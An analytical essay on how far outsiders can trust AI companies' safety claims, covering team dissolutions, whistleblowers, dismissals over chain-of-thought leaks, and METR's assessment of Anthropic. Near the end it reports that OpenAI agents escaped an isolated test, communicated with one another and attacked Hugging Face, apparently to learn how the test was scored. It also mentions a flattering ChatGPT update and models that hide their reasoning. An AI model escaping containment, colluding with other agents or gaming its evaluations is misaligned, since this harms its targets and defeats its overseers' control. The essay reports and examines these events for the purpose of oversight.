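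The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage had got worse since November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and lost his influence after Altman returned. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team had no secure claim to its budget, and the sources thought only Sutskever had had the standing to argue for it.

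OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Bloomberg reported that the company would fold their work into its broader research (cited in Goldman, 2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. That choice of research method is defensible, but it meant less of the work OpenAI had promised, because tests on today's models may not show how to control a system far more capable than its testers.

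Leike moved to a competitor, Anthropic, to continue the work. So did John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had taken charge of its alignment research (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) after Leike left.

### Three changes at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI dissolved two more teams before the summer of 2026. In October 2024 it closed AGI Readiness, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for human-level AI. In February 2026 it dissolved Mission Alignment and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam resigned in July, according to Gizmodo.

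Days later OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. Its research chief, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Heidecke's work had included tests for dangerous abilities. Stan noted that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years.

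Mark Chen explained the merger by saying that safety work should be integrated with model development (Jackson Chen, 2026, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). That is a good argument for involving safety staff early. But the merger also made one executive responsible both for producing research and for finding reasons to hold it back. When those goals conflict, the disagreement may never reach anyone above her.

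The next change is harder to establish. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks such as biological misuse. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, relayed the explanation that OpenAI was simplifying its structure before a stock-market listing.

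OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026). The spokesperson said that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, and the newspaper did not withdraw its story.

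So the two sides disagreed more about whether the people doing the work still formed a team than about who those people were. That matters if dangers combine. A model that is only moderately good at biology and hacking might still be able to break into a laboratory and use what it finds there. Specialists who each test one subject could pass the model unless somebody puts their results together. Constantin concluded that no single team could still do this, though Jain might.

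Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job, whereas Dent referred to staff cuts. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic that February, stayed to work on self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that other experienced people left, including the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams. Some employees told the press they saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability.

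### Meta and Virtue AI, 2026

In June 2026, Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, and other members of the start-up. Virtue AI made tools that attacked AI systems to find weaknesses, and others that restrained the systems while they ran. A memo to Meta's staff described keeping its products safe and trustworthy as "foundational", according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's research laboratory. These were senior positions, but the reporting lines don't show that the newcomers could block a release.

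By October 2 the founders of Virtue AI were leaving Meta. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned", and blamed different working styles. He added that the laboratory was still focused on safety. The founders' account is not public, and a clash of working styles could mean a dispute about anything from office hours to whether to ship a product. Meta did not say who would take over their work.

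### Spread through the firm, or reduced?

The cases have two main possible explanations, which predict different things. The firm may have spread the work among more groups, or it may have reduced the work but kept describing it in the same terms.

| Measure | If the firm spread the work | If the firm reduced the work | Can outsiders observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Similar total across the firm | Lower total | Sometimes, from staff or the firm |
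| Budget | Similar money and computing power | Less of both | Almost never |
| Sign-off rights | Someone outside the product group can still refuse a launch | The right lapses or passes to the product group | Partly, from written policies |
| Published assessments | As frequent and detailed as before | Fewer, later or thinner | Yes |
| Delayed releases | Still occur for safety reasons | Become rarer | Only if announced or leaked |

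The reported number of staff doing this work rose at Microsoft, while Twitter's team almost vanished. At OpenAI, the former researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that the number of people working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 within months. He had resigned because he distrusted the leadership, so he was not a neutral witness. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but did not give another number. A fall in headcount also doesn't necessarily mean that a firm decided to employ fewer safety staff, because some may have resigned or been dismissed, as safety researchers at OpenAI were in October 2026 (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).

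Budgets, especially for computing power, would be more informative than headcounts, because 25 researchers without chips can't run many experiments. Superalignment is the only case where a public promise can be compared with a leaked estimate, and the comparison is strong evidence of a reduction in resources.

OpenAI's sign-off process is partly public. Under its published framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. The AI newsletter Obsolete reported in 2025 that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under this group, chaired by Agarwal. Breaking up the preparedness team would therefore change who prepares the evidence but not who makes the decision. It could still weaken the review, because a committee that receives several separate reports may not ask for one that is missing.

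Published assessments are the easiest measure to check. Twitter stopped publishing its assessments, which is consistent with the work having been reduced. Microsoft began an annual report on responsible AI in 2024, and OpenAI kept issuing system cards for its main models, which is consistent with the claim that the work continued. But OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Laws and customers increasingly demand such documents, so a firm might keep publishing them even with fewer people working on them.

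After its two reorganisations in 2026, OpenAI paused some training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. This is some evidence that the safety staff still had influence, but executives alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face could have made the same decisions with a much smaller safety staff.

Twitter clearly reduced the work. OpenAI reduced its research on controlling future systems when it closed Superalignment, even though the team's staff moved to other jobs. Microsoft probably spread much of its work across other teams, but lost a group with a particular skill. The evidence on Meta's 2023 team and OpenAI's preparedness team is too thin to choose between the two explanations. Google's case fits neither explanation well, because Google planned to expand the work under new leaders.

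### Did product failures follow?

To show that closing a team caused a later scandal, we need evidence that the reorganisation removed a check, that the check was likely to catch the fault, and that somebody had the power to act on it. The order of events alone doesn't establish this.

In February 2023, four months after Microsoft's ethics and society team shrank to seven people, the chatbot for the company's Bing search engine told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. The cut may have contributed, but there is no public evidence that the full team would have tested conversations as long as the columnist's, or that anyone would have delayed the launch if it had.

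In another case, the same team did warn in writing that Bing's image generator could harm artists by imitating their work, and it suggested blocking the names of living artists. Former employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched a trial without doing so. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address the team's concerns. Even by the employees' account, Microsoft ignored the advice while the team still existed, so closing the team did not cause the problem.

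A failure at Meta reflects even worse on internal review. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's rules for its chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and removed the passage. The company had broken up its Responsible AI team less than two years earlier, but it still had a chief ethicist, who approved the rules along with legal, policy and engineering staff, according to Reuters.

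In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and it published an unusually useful account of what went wrong. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its automated tests and users' ratings looked good. None of its launch tests measured flattery. The account traces the failure to the launch decision and the missing test rather than to the closure of Superalignment eleven months before, since that team mostly studied how to control far more capable systems.

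The attack on Hugging Face took place on July 11–13, 2026, within days of the news that OpenAI was merging safety into research, so the merger can hardly have shaped a test that was already under way or about to begin. The reported end of the preparedness team came about two weeks after the attack, too late to have caused it. Older cuts or departures may have contributed, but the public evidence does not establish that.

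So none of these failures can be confidently traced to a reorganisation. The lack of a proven link is only weak evidence that the reorganisations were harmless, because the emails and test results that would prove one are internal to the firms.

### Other reasons the record looks worse

General layoffs explain some of the timing, but not why Twitter and Microsoft chose to cut these people. Twitter dismissed about half of its workforce but kept only one person from the team of 16. Microsoft cut less than 5% of its workforce but eliminated everyone left on the ethics and society team.

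Firms also release AI products more often than they used to, and journalists and regulators look harder for faults. If a firm launches 20 products a year, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure, and half of the failures become public, outsiders will hear of one a year on average. If the firm doubles its launches and better reporting makes three quarters of the failures public, they will hear of three. Someone who knew only that the firm had closed its ethics team in the meantime would probably blame the closure, even though each product is as likely to fail as before.

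Reports of team closures can also understate how much safety capacity a firm has lost. Newer models can do more damage, so a firm may need more safety work each year just to keep the risk constant. A team that stays at 30 people while the models' abilities grow quickly may in effect have shrunk.

A firm may also reorganise a team because it was already performing badly. Later failures could then come from the old arrangement, and a drop in failures might mean only that a run of bad luck had ended.

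### What the cases mean for credibility

A reorganisation by itself should change an outsider's opinion of a firm's sincerity only a little. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a sincere firm in a competitive market has a 50% chance of breaking up its central safety team, and an opportunistic firm has a 60% chance. An outsider who thought the firm equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic would, after seeing the team broken up, put the chance that it is sincere at about 45%.

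Failing to deliver a promised resource is much more damaging. If a sincere firm would have denied the Superalignment team the chips it needed with probability 0.1 and an opportunist with probability 0.4, the same outsider's estimate that the firm is sincere would fall from 50% to 20%. OpenAI had called the problem potentially fatal to humanity and named the share of computing power it would devote to it. Its leaders may still have believed the warning and thought other research more promising, but they did not publicly revise the promise when they changed their minds. Outsiders therefore have good reason to discount any later pledge of resources from OpenAI unless it publishes what it spends.

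The same reasoning applies less to Twitter and Meta, which had not built their reputations on warnings of catastrophe, so cutting an ethics team contradicted less of what they had said. The Virtue AI episode is mainly a reason to give Meta's next hiring announcement less weight. A firm gets good publicity on the day it hires safety experts, but most of the cost comes later, in salaries, computing power and postponed launches. If the experts leave within four months, the firm has paid very little of that cost.

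### What they mean for effectiveness

A firm can be sincere about a team that does nothing to make its products safer. Several of these teams were weak well before they closed. Meta's had to negotiate for every change, and Superalignment couldn't get chips. Closing such a team may remove little protection immediately, which is also a reason not to count it as much of a safeguard while it existed.

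Twitter's team has the clearest record of changing a product, because it reported a measurable fault and the company then largely removed the feature responsible. Closing the team probably deprived users of independent-minded research on an algorithm that chose what millions of people read. Superalignment's value is much harder to judge, because the team was meant to control machines that did not exist yet. Any harm from closing it might appear years later, in a system built without the research it could have done.

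The firms could run a better test than outsiders can. When Microsoft or Meta moved specialists into product groups, some groups presumably got more of them than others. The company could compare how the number of serious faults changed in each group, allowing for how many products the group launched and how risky they were. The count would need to include faults that reviewers caught before launch, since a group with no reviewers might report very few.

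## What do departures, dismissals and protests by staff show?

A firm's staff see emails and test results that outsiders rarely see, and some eventually talk. Months before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives answered that slower testing would put the release schedule at risk. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), the New York Times reported the exchange, and 20 House Democrats repeated it in an October letter to Altman.

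Staff testimony is most useful when it is this specific. OpenAI could rebut the story by producing the messages, and the employees gave their warning before the attack, so hindsight didn't shape it. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when run on a replay of it. This fits the employees' complaint, although it is easier to design a monitor to catch an attack that has already happened.

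### Why staff make good and bad witnesses

Employees hear what their leaders say in private, and many own shares that lose value if the public stops trusting the firm. Those who criticise the firm are therefore usually speaking against their own financial interest, which makes them more believable, especially if they give up pay to speak out.

But each employee sees only part of the firm. A researcher who trains models may know exactly how fast they are improving but very little about how the board decides on a launch. Contented staff seldom say publicly why they stay, so outsiders hear mostly from unhappy ones. Those who leave may also bear a grudge, work for a competitor, or enjoy the attention.

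Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. At least four of them had apparently not signed the staff letter of November 2023 that demanded Altman's return. They may have understood the company better than their colleagues, or they may already have distrusted Altman.

About 95% of the staff signed that letter. Altman's dismissal had put a planned sale of employees' shares in doubt, so most of them had a financial reason to want him back. Few could have known what the directors knew about him. The number of signatures was therefore poor evidence of whether the board had been right to dismiss him.

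### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason to keep quiet. That month the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a release promising never to criticise it. They could not disclose that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then criticised OpenAI, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude them from the share sales it organised, which were the main way to turn that stake into cash.

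Employees who resign normally lose their unvested equity, since it is pay for work they haven't yet done. Taking vested equity is more like demanding past wages back. Many companies offer extra severance pay in exchange for silence, but OpenAI threatened to take equity its staff already had.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign and said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company. The New York Times later valued the equity at about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

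Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity and carried Altman's signature. Chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove that he lied. It also isn't very reassuring that OpenAI never used the power, because the threat could keep people quiet without being carried out.

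Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where OpenAI had made the same promise to them, and dropped that promise from its standard exit papers. Former staff still had to keep the company's secrets.

The agreements make earlier silence much harder to interpret. Suppose one leaver in five has serious concerns about safety, and half of those would speak up if they were free to. There is then about an 11% chance that a leaver who says nothing has such concerns. If the threat to their equity leaves only one in 20 of the worried leavers willing to speak up, the chance rises to 19%, almost the same as the 20% for all leavers. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence of whether they thought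 OpenAI was safe.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. On September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he announced that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He complained that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake.

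Coxon also answered the theory that warnings are marketing, in posts quoted by the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but express fear in private. Firms that exaggerated the danger to sell their products would probably sound more frightened in public than in private. He didn't name the executives, so nobody can check what they said to him. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

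He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. Anthropic went public that November, so the shares could have been worth a good deal, though the amount is undisclosed. Giving them up makes it unlikely that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI just as harshly.

Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He worried about what the pressure to race would make it do later. He is a useful witness to what his colleagues believed, but he did not claim to have seen misconduct there.

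Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him the next day in a public post, speaking for himself and not the company. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Anthropic defended its safeguards by citing its scaling policy.

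Hubinger's admission is in some ways better evidence than Coxon's resignation, because he runs the work he was describing and still had a job to lose. Few companies would advertise that they have no plan for controlling the product they are trying to build, though a reputation for candour may help Anthropic.

Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing in the conservative outlet The Blaze, suspected that the resignation was less spontaneous than it looked. He wrote that a communications firm, DEY, was seeking interviews for Coxon the following day, and that it had worked with prominent campaigners against advanced AI. He cited earlier reporting for this but did not identify the source.

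Professional help would suggest that Coxon wanted a large audience and perhaps that campaigners had helped him plan. It would not show that he made up his account or was paid to give it. But if campaigners did help, his resignation and their campaigns are not entirely separate evidence.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. They had earlier been involved in a dispute about how much of an AI model's reasoning people should be able to read.

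Many models write out their reasoning as they work through a problem. Staff can read this "chain of thought" to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. A 2025 paper led by Balesni and Korbak argued that companies should keep this reasoning readable. In August 2026 Balesni and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but the company began looking for the source of the leak.

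OpenAI's security staff suspected three of its researchers of passing secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, who had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. These details come from *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

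The table sets out the two accounts, based on that report, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* and The Indian Express (2026).

| Point in dispute | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators | The stated reasons were a pretext for punishing safety advocacy or outside contacts |
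| Leaking secrets | They mishandled sensitive information | They never gave confidential information to outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information |
| Signal messages | Staff had no approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are normal security practice, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI told her it was the reason, although she had asked to lose the access and had reported opening an email by mistake |
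| Explanation given | Employment matters are generally private | They received nothing in writing |

OpenAI's account has some support. The company had tolerated a good deal of criticism from these researchers. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, cites a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Any AI company would investigate a suspected leak of its model designs, and disappearing messages destroy evidence of whether anyone leaked them.

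However, Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns, so protecting their privacy doesn't explain why OpenAI gave them no written reasons, though fear of a lawsuit might. The reason Wang says she was given is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that her access wasn't a problem.

Neither side has to be lying. Balesni said part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. If so, OpenAI may have sincerely believed that the researchers were untrustworthy, and their safety work may have hurt them only because it put them in touch with the man the company suspected.

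In April 2024, OpenAI had also dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. These dismissals could mean that OpenAI uses leak investigations against its critics. But safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most staff do, so even an honest investigation would be more likely to implicate them.

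The public evidence doesn't show what information, if any, the three mishandled. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissing them.

Whichever side is right, the dismissals may discourage other staff from speaking. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Employees who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably avoid some that are allowed. The three therefore asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations, but thezvi noted that it would have said this even if it disagreed.

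Companies can set clear rules about what staff may share with outside assessors. Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model designs. When OpenAI agreed in November to admit outside assessors, one of them, Apollo Research, could talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI had approved in advance. If anyone else approached Apollo, it had to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This arrangement would be little help to an employee who wants to report a problem without the company knowing.

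### "Pacing the Frontier"

Wang had also signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published in July 2026 after the Hugging Face attack. She and her two colleagues say she coined the term "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced AI so that safety research can catch up. The letter asked the US government to pace AI development, and the Wall Street Journal described it as a call for an international effort.

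Wang counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading laboratories, which implies a total workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. The letter shows that serious worry extended beyond a few executives or dissidents. It doesn't show what the other employees thought. Some may have disagreed, and others may have been afraid to sign or never have seen the letter.

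The 1,386 signatories were also not independent witnesses, because many had probably reacted to the same attack and discussed it with the same colleagues. A few people describing different internal failures could tell outsiders more than a thousand who agree about one public incident.

In September Altman and Amodei endorsed the idea of pacing. Later support from their staff is less informative, because an employee risks little by agreeing with the boss. The July signatures are better evidence because they came before those endorsements, though staff may already have known their leaders were sympathetic.

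Staff may also have influenced their leaders. A chief executive who needs scarce researchers has good reason to endorse what many of them want, even if he doesn't share their fear. The letter therefore makes the endorsements weaker evidence of what Altman and Amodei believed.

The signatories had less to lose than Coxon did. If every company slowed down together, their employers could keep their market positions, and the signatories could keep their jobs and shares. Someone worried about a race should also want a common limit, so this doesn't make their request insincere.

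### What whistleblower laws cover

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

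California's general labour law protects employees who tell the government or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on large AI developers, also protects some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law. A catastrophic risk here is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

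This protection covers only staff whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who makes one.

| Example | Do SB 53's whistleblower rules protect the employee? |
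|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the attorney general that the firm broke its published safety framework | Yes |
| A safety tester tells her manager about a specific catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Yes |
| A pretraining researcher reports the same danger | Probably not, unless managing such risks is part of the job |
| A safety tester tells a newspaper or an outside researcher | No |
| A safety tester says the race to build superintelligence is reckless | Probably not, because the danger is too general |

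The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI might qualify for some of this protection. Balesni discussed his proposal on readable reasoning with a senior executive, but to qualify he would have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. SB 53 would not protect his conversations with Greenblatt. Even if the law protected his warnings inside the company, OpenAI could win by proving it would have dismissed him anyway for mishandling information.

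Federal securities law also protects staff who report suspected fraud against investors, and a Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the commission. Since Anthropic sold shares to the public, an employee who found that it had hidden a known danger from investors could report it under these protections. But Anthropic has told investors that AI could cause a catastrophe, so an employee who merely agreed with that warning would have no fraud to report.

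In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to close part of the gap. It would protect contractors as well as employees who report that a firm has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Even this wording might not cover Coxon's complaint, which was about the direction of a whole industry.

The House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, but employees might find a public promise hard to enforce. OpenAI could go further by itself and give employees a contractual right to discuss safety with named outside organisations. Such a clause would be riskier for a firm with serious failures to hide, so offering it would be some evidence of good faith.

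## Can outside evaluators and courts check what the firms say?

An employee who speaks out has seen only part of the firm and may lose their job over it. An outside evaluator can ask for data from across the company, but only if the company agrees. Once somebody sues, a court can order the company to hand over documents. By November 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had examined Anthropic from the inside, and California had sued OpenAI.

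### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its findings on November 5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It investigated how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from using AI to build AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had based his September call for a slowdown partly on this acceleration. Outsiders couldn't check his claim from the products on sale, because Anthropic was using newer, unreleased models.

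METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and relied instead on records and interviews (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The records included the models' scores on standard tests, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR held about 15 interviews with key staff (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive to share.

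Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and results that somebody can check. The team said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

Some of the evidence is public. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 its models' scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa points out that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks varies, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally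 well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The index alone is therefore fairly weak support for METR's conclusion, which also depended on evidence that the public cannot see.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. If the pace had exactly doubled, an 80% share would mean that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

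Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls. They said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, the company as a whole would speed up much less. If a project takes five weeks of programming and five weeks of waiting for a model to train, programming 12 times as fast would shorten it from ten weeks to about five and a half, which is less than double the pace.

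METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, computing power or data would stop progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because its view of these limits had changed several times during the assessment.

METR's conclusion is more persuasive because its team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi. The team moved towards Amodei's view after seeing the data. This supports the factual part of his warning, that AI development was speeding up and that AI was helping to cause it. It doesn't show that the acceleration will end in disaster. It is also weak evidence about his motives, because a company about to sell its shares has no reason to fear a report that its products are improving twice as fast as before.

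### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that, because of the redactions, the public had to rely on its judgement more than it thought ideal.

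Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but they are hard to separate, because a firm would remove the same pages whether it feared a race or the loss of customers. A better test is whether Anthropic would let somebody outside METR read the full report in confidence. thezvi suggested that Congress should obtain it with a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents.

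METR has accepted redactions before, but they mattered less than those in the Anthropic assessment, which removed most of the reasons for believing the result. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what it had left out, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that the omissions had not affected the conclusions or the tone.

### A public estimate and a private one

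METR also read the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

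Anthropic's public statement was probably accurate but could easily mislead. Someone who owes $1,970 can truthfully say they owe less than $2,000, but a lender who hears only this may imagine a much smaller debt.

The difference between the reports counts against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates its models' abilities to impress customers, because here Anthropic made them sound less impressive. But saying that its research is not yet twice as fast may also reduce the pressure on Anthropic to explain what it will do about the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its scaling policy. METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed that threshold already, based on her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

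Anthropic deserves some credit for letting METR compare the two reports, since it must have known that METR might publish an unflattering conclusion. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" about the risks from automated research. It objected that Anthropic had drawn too much from a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR what METR called unprecedented access to internal data, although an opportunistic firm would more likely have looked for a less critical evaluator.

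### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, gave outsiders a chance to check a firm's account of an accident. OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test and spent about two and a half days attacking the company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI reached that conclusion on July 20 and announced it the next day.

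On August 26 OpenAI published its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own reports. METR studied what the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test, rather than to steal the answers.

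These findings made OpenAI's account more informative. The number of agents involved shows that the fault extended beyond a single program. Their apparent aim also suggests an ordinary cause, since software trained to do well on tests may find ways to do so that nobody intended. Such a cause would make the accident no less worrying, because every leading firm trains its models on tests.

Hugging Face had its own evidence of what had reached its computers, but the records of the agents' reasoning belonged to OpenAI, so the investigators needed OpenAI's cooperation to explain why the attack happened. They also studied only one incident, and OpenAI has since reported many others to California's attorney general.

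### Evaluators with desks and laptops

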